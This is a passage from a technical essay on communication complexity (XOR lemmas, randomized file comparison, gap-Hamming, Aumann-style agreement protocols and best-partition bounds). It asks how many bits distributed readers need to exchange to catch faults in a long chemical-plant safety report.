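For a fixed number of messages and a large enough C, this is on the order of nC, the communication needed to answer every copy separately. The divisor grows very quickly with r, so the result is most useful when readers send one note each or answer a few follow-up questions. *XOR Lemmas for Communication via Marginal Information* (Iyer and Rao, 2023) removes the limit on the number of messages, but covers only protocols that use at most about C√n bits, reduced by a logarithmic factor.

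The "− 1" in Yu's bound reflects a real exception. If the original question is whether Alice's bit differs from Bob's, the XOR of any number of copies takes two bits of communication, because each party can first compute the parity of their own bits, as the readers did with the warnings.

Sherstov (2026), in *Optimal XOR Lemmas for Information Complexity*, showed how narrow this exception is. Sherstov measures how much Alice and Bob must learn about each other's data rather than how many bits they send. Among questions that have an answer on every pair of strings, the only exceptions are those whose answer is the XOR of something Alice can compute alone and something Bob can compute alone. For every other such question, getting the XOR of n copies right two thirds of the time requires them to learn on the order of n times as much as getting one copy right with an error rate of 1/(3n), which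 is one mistake in 300 when n is 100.

Inner product is itself an XOR of this kind. In each copy, Alice and Bob determine whether they are both free in one slot, which they can do with two bits, but computing the XOR of a thousand copies takes nearly a thousand bits.

XOR lemmas therefore make it easy to construct problems that are hard on average, but they are weak evidence that ordinary verdicts are too. A safety report usually fails if any one part fails, and a second fault doesn't cancel the first as it would in an XOR. Sign errors in a long calculation do cancel in pairs, but a reader who sees whole steps can count the errors in them and send the parity as one bit, so the problem is hard only if individual steps are split between readers.

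### Rare ones and short lists

Every question with a high randomised lower bound has a hard input distribution, but the inputs in real tasks need not follow it. Suppose the chemical plant has 10,000 valves. Alice's half of the report lists the valves with a reduced pressure rating, and Bob's half lists the valves that a procedure will put under high pressure. If only 0.5% of the valves have a reduced rating, Alice's list has about 50 entries. There are roughly 2^450 ways to choose 50 valves out of 10,000, so she can send the whole list in about 450 bits instead of 10,000. Even identifying each valve by a 14-bit number takes only 700 bits. If fifty readers share Alice's half, each has about one valve to report, which fits in a fifty-word note.

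Once Bob has the list, he can answer any question about the two lists together, including inner product. If Bob's string is random and Alice's has at most 50 ones, the lower bound in *Error-Correcting Data Structures* is about 447 bits for computing inner product correctly two thirds of the time. Inner product therefore needs nearly as much communication as sending the whole list, but that is a small amount because the list is short.

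If Bob's list is as sparse as Alice's and unrelated to it, the expected number of valves on both lists is a quarter. The lists share no valve about 78% of the time, so always answering "no conflict" meets the usual standard of being right two thirds of the time, without any communication. A safety officer would find this useless, because it misses every conflict. Bottesch and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two thirds of the inputs have the same known answer and the rest form a hard problem. No communication is needed if the allowed error rate is one third, but lowering it to one quarter requires communication on the order of n. A task can therefore be easy on average and still contain a minority of hard inputs, which may be the ones that matter in oversight.

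The list also stays short only if Alice's readers know what to look for. The reader of page 40 didn't, so the list would have to include every detail that some possible page elsewhere could make important. At twenty such details per page, the list for 500 pages would have 10,000 entries.

### When a real task would resemble the hard distribution

Roughgarden describes the conditions a hard distribution for disjointness must meet, and most of them carry over to real tasks. Both answers must be reasonably likely. An audit where faults are rare fails this condition if all mistakes count equally, but an overseer who cares mostly about missed faults should judge a protocol on a mixture of sound and faulty reports, which meets the condition. Each side must also hold many facts that could matter, too varied for a short list. The two sides' inputs must also be correlated, since otherwise about √n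 bits suffice.

Hardness also depends on how the input is split, because the facts that need comparing must be held by different readers. If the halves are unrelated, the question has to be more like inner product, where the answer depends on many comparisons between the halves, and no small group of them determines it.

Few checks on a chemical plant would meet all these conditions if its parts were designed separately and faults were accidental. The closest match is a pair of long, detailed plans that two teams have adjusted to each other case by case, leaving perhaps one conflict. Someone who wanted to hide a conflict could try to create such a pair deliberately.

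## How much is saved by random checks and approximate answers?

Suppose a regulator has the copy of a safety report that it approved, the plant has the copy its engineers use, and they want to check whether the two files are identical. Without randomness, they must exchange about as many bits as the file contains, which might be a billion for a scanned report. If they share random bits, they can exchange just 20 bits and have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a difference.

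The 20 bits are random fingerprints of Alice's file, which Bob compares with his own. For each one, they toss a shared coin once for every position in the file, and each takes the parity of their own bits at the positions where it came up heads. If the files differ, suppose the coin for one of the differing positions is tossed last. One file has a 1 there and the other has a 0, so heads flips exactly one of the two parities and tails flips neither. The parities therefore disagree with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier tosses were. Twenty independent checks all miss the difference with probability 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

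Parity works here because changing a single bit in a billion alters half of the parities that Alice might send. Comparing a few thousand randomly chosen positions would almost certainly miss that change. A mismatch proves that the files differ, so only a "match" can be wrong. The guarantee holds for every pair of files, as long as nobody chose them knowing how the coins would land.

*Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality* (Mande and de Wolf, 2021) shows that, with shared coins, Alice and Bob can check whether their files are equal with error probability ε by sending log(1/ε) bits, which is optimal up to a constant. Ten more bits therefore make a mistake about a thousand times less likely. If the files differ, Alice and Bob can find the first difference by comparing fingerprints of the first halves to see which half contains it, then repeating the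 process on that half. For files of a billion bits, this takes 30 rounds and about 600 bits of communication.

They can also check whether the files differ in at most three places. They use shared coin flips to assign each position to one of 100 buckets, and Alice sends the parity of each bucket. Bob counts the buckets where his parity differs and answers yes if there are at most three. Files with three differences or fewer always pass, and other files pass less than 10% of the time, however long they are.

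Hatami and Hatami (2024), in *Structure in Communication Complexity and Constant-Cost Complexity Classes*, survey problems like these, for which the communication needed with shared random bits stays below a fixed limit as the inputs grow. Not all such problems reduce to a few file comparisons. *Equality is Far Weaker than Constant-Cost Communication* (2025) constructs one for which a protocol without randomness would need a number of perfect file comparisons that grows as a power of n. But disjointness and inner product take on the order of n bits even with shared randomness.

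### Whose coins?

Twenty checks on a billion-bit file use 20 billion coin flips. If Alice flipped the coins privately and had to tell Bob the results, she would send twenty times as many bits as the file contains. Newman proved in 1991 that she can avoid sending this much, and Mande and de Wolf sharpened his theorem.

Before they see their files, Alice and Bob agree on a list of B sequences of coin flips. Later Alice picks one at random, using her private coins, and sends only its number, which takes log B bits. The list must work for every pair of files. Suppose the original protocol errs with probability ε, and call a list bad for a pair if the protocol errs on more than a fraction ε(1 + δ) of its sequences. Mande and de Wolf show that for a random list of

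B = 6n / (δ²ε)

sequences, the chance of being bad for any given pair is below 2^(−2n). There are only 2^(2n) pairs, so the chance of being bad for at least one of them is below 1, and some list must be good for all of them.

For files of a billion bits and an error of one in a million, private coins raise the total from 20 bits to about 74. The list would have more than ten quadrillion entries, so real programs use hash functions with short random seeds instead. The theorem implies that, for every problem, shared coins save at most on the order of log n bits over private ones.

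*Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, 2014) studies the case between shared and private randomness, where Bob sees the same coins as Alice but misreads each one with some small probability. These errors ruin the parity check. If Bob misreads 1% of a billion coins, he and Alice disagree on whether to include each of ten million positions, so their parities typically match only about half the time even when their files are identical.

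Alice and Bob can tolerate a few misread coins by using sums, which change only a little as a result. In one version, they first encode their files with an error-correcting code, which turns any two different files into longer strings that differ in about half their positions. They count heads as +1 and tails as −1, add up the coins where the encoded file has a one, and subtract the coins where it has a zero. Alice sends only the sign of her total, and Bob compares it with the sign of his own. If Bob misreads one coin in ten, the signs agree about 80% of the time for identical files and about 50% of the time for different ones. Comparing a hundred signs gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, for files of any length.

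If a problem can be solved with k bits using perfectly shared coins, it can be solved with imperfectly shared coins using at most exponentially many bits in k, or k plus on the order of log n if that is less. Canonne and colleagues also proved that some problems need the exponential increase when n is large. In one of them, Alice has a set containing one in every q items, and the question is whether Bob has at least 90% of her items or less than 60%. With perfectly shared coins, they go through the items in the same random order. Alice tells Bob the position of the first item in her set, which takes about log q bits, and he checks whether he has that item too. They can answer the question by repeating this a few times. With imperfectly shared coins, their orders don't match, so the position Alice sends can refer to a different item in Bob's order, and the problem takes at least on the order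 of √q bits.

About log n perfectly shared coins are enough to compare n-bit files with a fixed amount of communication. Kundu and Lalonde (2026), in *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement*, proved that if the coins are imperfectly shared, the number required grows as a power of n.

This should matter little to an overseer, because a coordinator can send every reader the same random seed before they start. If Alice's and Bob's coins don't all match, they can correct the differences by exchanging extra bits. When Bob misreads 1% of the coins, this takes about eight bits for every hundred coins they want to agree on.

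### Approximate answers need coins too

An overseer might only need to know what share of two records' positions differ, to within one percentage point, rather than whether the records are identical. Without coin flips, allowing an approximate answer hardly helps. There are at least 2^(0.53n) files of n bits such that any two differ in at least a tenth of their positions. If a protocol without coin flips used fewer than 0.53n bits, two of these files would lead to the same conversation when Alice and Bob both hold the first and when they both hold the second. As in the proof for exact comparison, the same conversation would then occur when Alice holds the first file and Bob holds the second. The protocol would give the same estimate for these two different files as for two identical ones, although the true answers are at least ten points apart, so it could not be within one point of both.

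Randomness doesn't help much if the answer has to be exact. Anyone who knows exactly how many positions differ between two strings, and how many ones each string has, can work out whether the corresponding sets overlap. Counting the differences exactly is therefore about as hard as disjointness.

With both relaxations the cost no longer depends on n. Alice and Bob use shared coins to pick k positions, Alice sends her bits there, and Bob works out the share that differ. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far this share can stray from the true one:

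P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2kt²).

For a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01) and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so

k = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445.

About 18,500 positions are enough whether the records have a million bits or a trillion. The inequality holds for any share of differing positions and somewhat overstates the sample needed. The usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 even in the worst case, where half the positions differ. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the sample, but narrowing the margin of error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies it by a hundred.

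Shared coins can also help the coordinator estimate how many different valves the safety report mentions. The coins assign every valve a random number between 0 and 1, each reader sends the smallest number among the valves on their pages, and the coordinator keeps the smallest of all. Repeated mentions don't affect this number, whereas adding up the readers' counts would count a valve once for every reader who came across it. A sample of pages would miss valves that appear only once. With m different valves, the smallest number is 1/(m + 1) on average, so a value around 0.002 suggests about 500 valves. One value gives a rough estimate, and repeating the process a few hundred times reduces the error to about 10%. Roughgarden, who explains this method for data streams, notes that it needs both the coins and the approximation.

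### Close calls

Sampling requires a lot of communication when the margin is very small. In the gap-Hamming problem, Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits. They know that the strings differ in either at least n/2 + √n positions or at most n/2 − √n, and they have to determine which. For strings of a million bits, they have to distinguish at least 501,000 differences from at most 499,000.

Indyk and Woodruff introduced the Gap-Hamming-Distance problem in 2003, and researchers soon knew that it takes on the order of n bits if only Alice may send a message. Whether two-way communication could reduce this remained open until *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance* (Chakrabarti and Regev, 2010) proved that any randomised protocol needs on the order of n bits. Sending the whole string is therefore within a constant factor of optimal.

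Two random n-bit strings differ in about n/2 positions, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The main step of the proof shows, roughly, that a short conversation can't remove this spread. The conversation leaves a very large set of strings that Alice might have and another that Bob might have, and the number of differences between random members of two such sets can't be tightly concentrated around n/2. A few conversations do reveal whether the strings differ in more or fewer than half their positions. For example, if Alice's first 100√n bits are all zeros and Bob's are all ones, the strings almost certainly differ in more than half. Chakrabarti and Regev had to show that such cases make up too few of the inputs for a short conversation to succeed overall.

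The gap-Hamming bound holds even when both strings are independent and uniformly random, provided the protocol must keep its overall error rate below a small constant. Inner product is also hard on such inputs, but disjointness becomes much easier when the two sets are chosen independently.

For a general gap g in place of √n, the communication needed is on the order of n or n²/g² bits, whichever is smaller. Sampling achieves this, and no protocol does much better. To see why, take two strings of n²/g² bits and repeat every bit g²/n times, which makes the strings n bits long. The hard gap for the short strings is the square root of their length, n/g, and the repetition increases it to g. A protocol that used much less communication on the long strings would therefore violate the lower bound for the short ones. For a million bits and a gap of one percentage point, n²/g² is 10,000, which agrees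 with the sampling calculation up to a constant factor.

Chakrabarti and Regev obtained the same order-n bound for estimating, to within about √n, how many elements two sets share, when neither the overlap nor the rest is a negligible share of the whole. But an overseer probably has little reason to need an estimate that precise, such as whether 49.9% or 50.1% of a million entries match. If a decision does depend on so small a difference, a larger sample won't save much compared with reading everything.

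These examples count things that are easy to check one at a time. In *Gap-Majority Lemmas in Communication Complexity*, Sawettamalya and Yu (2026) consider n separate questions that may each be hard, with yes and no equally likely. Suppose Alice and Bob must reveal I bits of information about their data to do slightly better than guessing on one question. Then estimating the number of yes answers to within about √n requires roughly n times I bits, less a constant for each question. A coarser estimate requires less communication because Alice and Bob can sample the questions, but they still have to communicate about each one they sample. If checking one chapter of a report means comparing it with all the others, estimating the share of faulty chapters reduces the number of such checks without making any of them easier.

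### Why parity has no approximate version

A yes-or-no answer can't be slightly wrong the way a share can, so the natural way to approximate one is to accept either answer for inputs close to the border between yes and no. This works for majorities. If a vote is within one percentage point of a tie, the overseer accepts either answer, and sampling decides the remaining cases with little communication. It doesn't work for parity, because changing any one bit flips the answer, so every input is on the border and no cases would remain to decide.

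Small mistakes affect parities much more than counts. Suppose readers answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time. The number of yes answers will be off by about 100 at most, which is one percentage point. But the parity, meaning whether that number is odd or even, will be right with a probability that exceeds one half by less than 10^(−87). Sampling doesn't help with parity either, because a single unsampled answer can change it.

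Plain parity takes so little communication that it doesn't need an approximation. Inner product would benefit from one, but almost all of its inputs are also on the border, where changing one bit flips the answer. An overseer can instead estimate the number of shared free slots. Sampling 18,445 slots is enough to estimate that number to within 1% of n, whereas determining whether it is odd or even takes nearly n bits.

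Tolerating an error of fixed size doesn't always help. The count of the most frequent item in a data stream is hard to estimate even to within 20%. In the proof Roughgarden gives, that count is either one or two, and telling which would show whether Alice's and Bob's lists overlap.

The table shows how much two parties must communicate. When they can use random coin flips, an "exact" answer must be right at least two thirds of the time on every input.

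| Question | Exact, no coins | Exact, shared coins | Approximate, no coins | Approximate, shared coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the bits | 1 bit each | 1 bit each | No useful version | No useful version |
| Are two files identical? (Approximate: identical, or at least 10% different?) | Order n | A few bits | Order n | A few bits |
| What share of positions differ? (Approximate: within one percentage point) | Order n | Order n | Order n | About 18,500 bits |
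| How many positions differ? (Approximate: within √n, near n/2) | Order n | Order n | Order n | Order n |
| Do two sets overlap? (Approximate: not at all, or in at least 10% of all slots?) | Order n | Order n | Order n | About 30 slots |
| How many different items are there? (Approximate: within 10%) | Order n | Order n | Order n | A few hundred short numbers |
| How often does the most frequent item occur? (Approximate: within 20%) | Order n | Order n | Order n | Order n |
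| Inner product mod 2 | Order n | Order n | No useful version | No useful version |
| Index problem, one message from Alice | Order n | Order n | No useful version | No useful version |

In the row on overlapping sets, the savings from random checks depend heavily on how large an overlap an overseer is willing to miss. Checking thirty random slots will reveal a 10% overlap about 96% of the time, but will almost never find a single shared slot among thousands.

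The fault with the valve on page 40 is even harder to catch, because a reader can see it only by reading page 812 as well. Someone who reads 100 random pages out of 1,000 has a 10% chance of catching a fault that is visible on one page, but only about a 1% chance of reading both pages of a conflicting pair. To catch that conflict 95% of the time, they would need to read about 975 pages.

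## How much is saved by shared background knowledge?

Readers can leave out of their notes whatever the coordinator already expects. These expectations form a prior, meaning the probabilities someone gives to the possible data before seeing any. If Alice and Bob share a prior, they can agree on a code with short codewords for likely messages and long ones for unlikely messages. A good code spends about log(1/p) bits on a message with probability p. In a long series of notes, one that Bob was 90% sure of getting takes about 0.15 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise takes about ten. The average length is close to the entropy of the prior,

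H = sum over all messages m, of p(m) × log(1/p(m)),

and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can do better on average.

Alice can leave out even more if her data resemble Bob's. Suppose each has a maintenance record with a million yes-or-no entries that look like coin flips, and both know that the two records differ in about 1% of the entries, at random places. Slepian and Wolf proved in 1973 that about 81,000 bits from Alice are enough for Bob to reconstruct her record, even though she doesn't know which entries differ.

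But the lower bounds can hold even when Alice and Bob share a prior. In a proof that uses a hard distribution, they can know that distribution and design their protocol for it, so they already have a perfect shared prior. For inner product, the prior makes every string equally likely, so no part of an input is predictable enough to omit. In Razborov's distribution for disjointness, Alice can compress her diary to about 0.81 bits per slot, because only about a quarter of the slots are free, but a reliable protocol still needs on the order of n bits. Background knowledge helps only if real data are more predictable than the hard distribution, or if the two sides' data are related in a simpler way.

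### When the priors differ

Suppose Alice leaves out a valve's pressure rating because it is 16 bar, the usual rating in the plants she knows. Bob assumes it is 10 bar, as in most plants he knows, and neither notices the mistake. Codes based on a shared prior are fragile in this way because the meaning of a codeword (or of silence) depends on the probabilities the code assumes.

In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan (2011) found a code that tolerates such differences. Alice gives each message m the probability P(m), Bob gives it Q(m), and the two probabilities never differ by more than a factor of α. They share a dictionary with a long random string of bits for every possible message. Alice sends just enough bits from the start of her message's string to rule out every other message that she considers at least 1/α² times as likely as her own. Among the messages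 whose strings start with those bits, Bob picks the one he considers most likely.

Bob always picks the right one. A wrong message would have to seem at least as likely to him as the true one. Since their probabilities differ by at most a factor α for each message, Alice would then consider the wrong message at least 1/α² times as likely as the true one, so she would already have ruled it out. She never has too many to rule out, because at most α²/P(m) messages can be that likely, and each bit she sends eliminates about half of those that remain. The average length is therefore at most about

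H(P) + 2 log α

bits, plus a small constant. If the priors differ by at most a factor of ten, this adds about seven bits to a message.

However, α applies to the whole message, and differences over separate details multiply. If a note covers 100 yes-or-no details and the priors can differ by a factor of two on each, α can reach 2^100. The guarantee then allows 200 extra bits, although Alice could send the 100 answers directly in 100 bits. The code is useful when people differ a little about the message as a whole, but not when they differ about most of its details.

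Readers may also be unsure what the coordinator is looking for. In *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty*, Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues (2015) model this by supposing that Bob wants to compute g(x, y), while Alice knows only a similar function f. The two functions differ on a fraction δ of inputs, and both parties know the distribution of the inputs. Ghazi and colleagues proved that agreeing on one version of the function first can take far more communication than sending all of Alice's data.

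They found a protocol that works around the uncertainty instead. If a single message of k bits is enough when both parties know the question, then on the order of k(1 + I) bits are enough when Alice knows it only roughly, where I is the mutual information between her data and Bob's. The error rate goes up by 2δ plus a chosen margin θ. If the data are independent, the uncertainty multiplies the communication only by a constant. But the constant in the proof grows as 1/θ², so a margin of one percentage point makes it at least 10,000.

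A slight misunderstanding of the question can add much more communication when the parties' data are related than when they are unrelated. In an example from Ghazi and colleagues, Alice and Bob hold nearly identical strings, and Bob wants to know whether the strings differ at an odd or even number of the positions on a certain list. If Alice has the list, she can send the parity of her bits at those positions, and Bob can work out the answer from that one bit. If some positions on her list are wrong, her parity includes bits that Bob can't correct for, because he doesn't know which positions they come from. The parties may then need on the order of √n bits to do noticeably better than guessing, however many messages they exchange, even if Alice's version of the question has the same answer as Bob's 80% of the time.

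### Exchanging opinions instead of data

Instead of exchanging data, Alice and Bob could tell each other how likely they think it is that the report is sound. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

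Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long the conversation takes to get there. In 2005 Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that it can be short. For the estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the parties need to exchange only

on the order of 1/(δε²) bits.

Alice and Bob can bring their estimates within ten percentage points of each other 90% of the time by exchanging on the order of 1,000 bits. The formula doesn't depend on how much data they have, so this is enough whether each has read ten pages or ten million.

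The proof relies on a curious property of Bayesian reasoners. Suppose Bob has put the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice now announces 90%. Aaronson points out that she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, and not a polite compromise such as 15%. His own evidence may push it above or below 90%, but she can't predict which. If a is Alice's estimate and b is Bob's next one, it follows that

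E[b²] = E[a²] + E[(b − a)²].

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is at least δε². Each message therefore raises the average squared estimate by at least that much. Since this average can't exceed 1, the disagreement lasts at most 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson also shows that two-bit messages are enough, so the parties don't have to send exact probabilities.

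The shared prior has to cover a great deal. Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, show that Aumann's result can fail when people interpret the same words differently, as well as when their priors differ. Aaronson thinks a truly common prior would include probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence, which removes the problem but requires the prior to cover even more. His method for agents with limited computing power also takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that exponent is a billion for the tolerances above.

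### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Aaronson's theorem lets two people with unlimited data agree on any question after exchanging a fixed number of bits. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer they agree on is accurate. Aaronson notes that for a random function of two n-bit strings, getting within 0.1 of the true value still takes on the order of n bits.

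*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) illustrates the gap with two fair coin flips. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins landed differently, which is the XOR of the two results. Seeing her coin gives Alice no information about the answer, so she estimates a 50% chance that they differ, and Bob does the same. They agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing, even though the two results together determine the answer.

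The same thing happens with inner product on random strings, where Alice and Bob both start with estimates of 50% (except when either has an all-zero string), and with disjointness under Razborov's distribution, where both start with estimates of 25%. Because their estimates already agree, Aaronson's protocol stops immediately without answering the original question.

The coin example takes little communication, because Alice can tell Bob how her coin landed. Exchanging opinions always fails when the evidence is complementary, but the task requires a lot of communication only when there is too much evidence to exchange directly.

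### When agreement is enough

Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition under which people who agree must also be nearly right. Their answer is that the evidence should be substitutable, so that Alice's evidence is worth no more to someone who already has Bob's than to someone who doesn't. Write err for the average squared error of the best possible estimate from given evidence. The condition is

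err(Bob's) − err(both) ≤ err(neither) − err(Alice's).

It must hold at the start, and also within every narrower set of possibilities that a conversation might leave open.

Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and Alice and Bob each read a gauge that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The squared error is 0.25 with no gauge, 0.09 with one and about 0.055 with both. The first reading therefore reduces the error by 0.16 and the second by only about 0.035, which satisfies the condition. With the two coins, the error stays at 0.25 after seeing one coin and drops to zero after seeing both, so the entire reduction comes from the second coin.

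Frongillo and colleagues proved that if the evidence is substitutable and a quarter of the average squared difference between the two estimates is at most ε, then each estimate has an average squared distance of at most

10 × ε^(1/3)

from what the parties would believe if they pooled everything. This is a loose guarantee. To ensure a typical error of at most ten percentage points, the estimates would have to agree to within about 0.006 of a percentage point. But Frongillo and colleagues also show that when the condition holds, a better protocol reaches an accuracy of ε with only on the order of log(1/ε) bits. Substitutable evidence therefore rules out the kind of hardness this whole debate is about, provided that an estimate will do and that the parties share a correct prior.

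Without the condition, two people may also nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree violently, as Aaronson notes. Frongillo and colleagues proved that this can't happen with substitutable evidence, where people who get close to agreement stay fairly close.

If the evidence misses the condition by at most δ on average, the bound on the squared distance grows by only δ. But a small average error can hide the faults an overseer cares about. Suppose 2% of safety reports contain a conflict between two pages, neither page on its own gives any hint of it, and the readers can judge everything else perfectly. For a report with no other fault, all the readers say it is 98% likely to be sound. They agree at once, and their average squared error on such reports is only about 0.02, but they miss every conflict.

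### Track records in place of priors

Real people and AI models don't share a correct prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) relies on their track records instead. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model see different facts about each patient and exchange forecasts until they roughly agree. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that, for instance, the outcome occurs on 70% of the occasions when the forecast is 70%. This must also hold among just the occasions when the other party's previous forecast had a particular value.

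Calibration is much easier to achieve than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and an existing model can learn it from past outcomes. Yet it lets two parties reach agreement as quickly as Aaronson's theorem does. Over a long enough series of cases, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's initial forecasts.

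Forecasts can improve and still be far less accurate than the combined data would allow. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, therefore compare the final forecasts with the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both parties' data. The class must meet a "weak learning" condition, which requires that whenever a rule in the class does better than always forecasting the average outcome, some rule that uses only Alice's data or only Bob's also does, if only slightly.

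Weighted sums meet this condition. If a weighted sum of all the data tends to rise and fall with the outcome, then Alice's part of the sum or Bob's part must do so too. Collina and colleagues therefore obtain forecasts that, over a long series, are almost as accurate as the best weighted sum of all the data (with a limit on the size of the weights). Alice and Bob send only forecasts, and the number of bits doesn't depend on how much data they have. A single exchange wouldn't be enough, because in one of the paper's constructions the best forecast from each side's data is a weighted sum, but no combination of the two initial forecasts is as accurate as the best weighted sum of all the data.

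The condition is weaker than substitutability, and this approach doesn't allow it to be weakened further. For any class that fails it, Collina and colleagues construct cases where the parties meet every requirement and still do worse than a rule in the class. In the two-coin example, the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the guarantee holds but is useless. A class that includes the XOR rule fails the condition because neither coin alone is predictive.

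Feedback is another obstacle for oversight. The main version of the protocol requires both parties to learn what really happened after each case. Doctors often do, but a regulator who approves a chemical plant may not find out for twenty years whether the report was sound, and for some faults the feedback would be an accident. Collina and colleagues have a version for a single case, but it again assumes a common prior. Two Bayesians who share a prior and reach agreement are about as accurate as the best weighted sum of their combined data, whatever the prior is.

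### Many objectives and many agents

Nayebi's lower bound concerns a larger negotiation, in which people and AI systems have to agree about many objectives, such as honesty, privacy and harmlessness. There are M objectives and N agents. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world, and D is the number of states. Every pair of agents must end up within ε of each other in their expected score for each objective, with high probability. Nayebi proved that there are objectives and priors for which any protocol needs at least on the order of

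M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this number, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because the number of pairs grows roughly as N². Asking for much closer agreement adds relatively little.

Differing priors can make the bound far larger. If the agents' priors are a distance ν apart, where zero means that they share one, the bound for a certain class of protocols becomes

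M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)).

D is usually enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion states. With five objectives, ten agents, ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.01, the formula gives over five billion bits without a common prior and about 3,300 with one, ignoring constants. The difference is large because agents with different priors may have to reconcile their probabilities state by state.

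This larger bound covers only protocols in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of different states by at most a fixed factor, and in which the agents first construct a common prior by a particular method and then use it to agree. It also assumes that the agents' initial knowledge overlaps in a particular chain-like pattern. Nayebi gives a protocol for the general problem that uses on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Its growth with D is therefore not far from the best possible for the protocols that the bound covers.

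Nayebi calls the setting a best case because the agents are rational, cooperative and computationally unlimited, and concluded in a June 2026 talk that anything inefficient for such agents is best avoided with real ones. However, the proof constructs worst-case objectives and priors, and it does not show that honesty and privacy behave like those objectives. The communication required can grow in proportion to M only if agreeing on one objective does little to help agents agree on the next, and many real objectives overlap. Nayebi advises choosing a small set of objectives, using the structure of the task, and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

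The bound also concerns agreement rather than accuracy. Agents who all said 50% about the two coins would meet Nayebi's criterion without exchanging any information. The bound is therefore evidence about how hard it is to agree, and it has little bearing on whether a hundred readers can find a fault in a report.

Agents who estimate probabilities by sampling also have trouble with rare events. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' priors differ by as little as ν, and they need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If the priors differ only on the probability of a one-in-a-million accident, the agents need about a million samples.

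### Surprises that neither reader can see

A shared prior makes a task easier to split when most of the data are as expected, or when each worker's evidence is informative by itself. Two inspectors who form overlapping impressions of the same plant can compare opinions. Workers who each compute part of a risk score can send subtotals. If the evidence is complementary, workers have to exchange the evidence itself, which takes few bits only if there isn't much of it or they know which parts could matter.

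For the valve on page 40, knowing what is typical isn't enough. Suppose the valve is rated for 10 bar and the procedure on page 812 reaches 16 bar. The combination is rare and dangerous, but each number is ordinary on its own, so neither reader would be surprised, and a code that omits ordinary details would omit both. It would help if both readers knew that ratings have to be compared with procedures. They would then report those numbers even when they look normal, and the notes would stay short as long as only a few kinds of detail need comparing.

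## Do real texts and engineered systems have local structure?

The difficulty of a communication problem depends as much on how the input is split as on the function being computed. Inner product mod 2 takes nearly n bits of communication when Alice has one n-bit string and Bob has the other. If each worker instead gets matching positions from both strings, the problem reduces to parity and takes one bit per worker.

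To separate the two, theorists use best-partition communication complexity, which is a question's cost under the most favourable equal split of the input:

D_best(f) = min over splits of the input positions into equal halves S and T, of D_S:T(f).

Here D_S:T(f) is the minimum number of bits that Alice and Bob must exchange in the worst case to compute f without error when Alice holds the positions in S and Bob holds those in T. The choice of split can depend on f but not on the input. S and T must be equal or nearly equal in size because otherwise one party could hold the whole input and the complexity would always be zero, as Hayes (2011) points out.

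According to *Applications to VLSI design and time-space tradeoffs* (Radhakrishnan, Harsha and Mukhopadhyay, 2011), comparing files, disjointness and inner product each take a constant number of bits of communication when the input is split between the two parties in the best way. For example, Alice could check both contractors' lists for the first half of the valves, and Bob could check both for the rest.

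Workers who start with a bad split can sometimes turn it into a good one. Suppose each reader of the safety report forwards every passage about a valve to the colleague responsible for that valve. The readers may exchange much of the report in total, so the lower bound still holds. But if the valves are spread evenly, each reader sends and receives only about ten pages, and the coordinator needs only one bit from each reader. Readers must be able to recognise which valve a passage is about, which is hard if page 812 just says to pressurise the feed line without naming the valve.

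### Questions with no cheap cut

Some questions require a lot of communication under every equal split of the input. In an example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the input is two n-bit files and a number i, and the question is whether the second file is the first shifted by i places, with the end wrapping round to the start. However the designer splits a long input equally, one party (say Alice) has at least a third of the first file and the other, Bob, has at least a third of the second. A random shift lines up at least n/9 of Alice's positions with Bob's on average, so some shift lines up at least n/9. If i is that shift and all the other bits in the files are zero, Alice and Bob must check whether two strings of at least n/9 bits are equal, which takes more than n/9 bits of communication without randomness.

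With shared coins, this question is easy again under any split. Alice and Bob first tell each other i, which takes about log n bits. They can then compare the files by random parities as before, each contributing the parity of the chosen bits they hold.

*On Multipartition Communication Complexity* (Ďuriš, Hromkovič and colleagues, 2001) shows the same contrast for linear codes, which are sets of strings that pass a fixed list of parity checks. Without coins, deciding whether a string belongs to certain codes takes a lot of communication, even if the protocol can use exponentially many different cuts. With shared coins, it takes a constant number of bits under any one cut, because a random combination of parity checks is itself a parity check, and each party can compute its part of that check separately.

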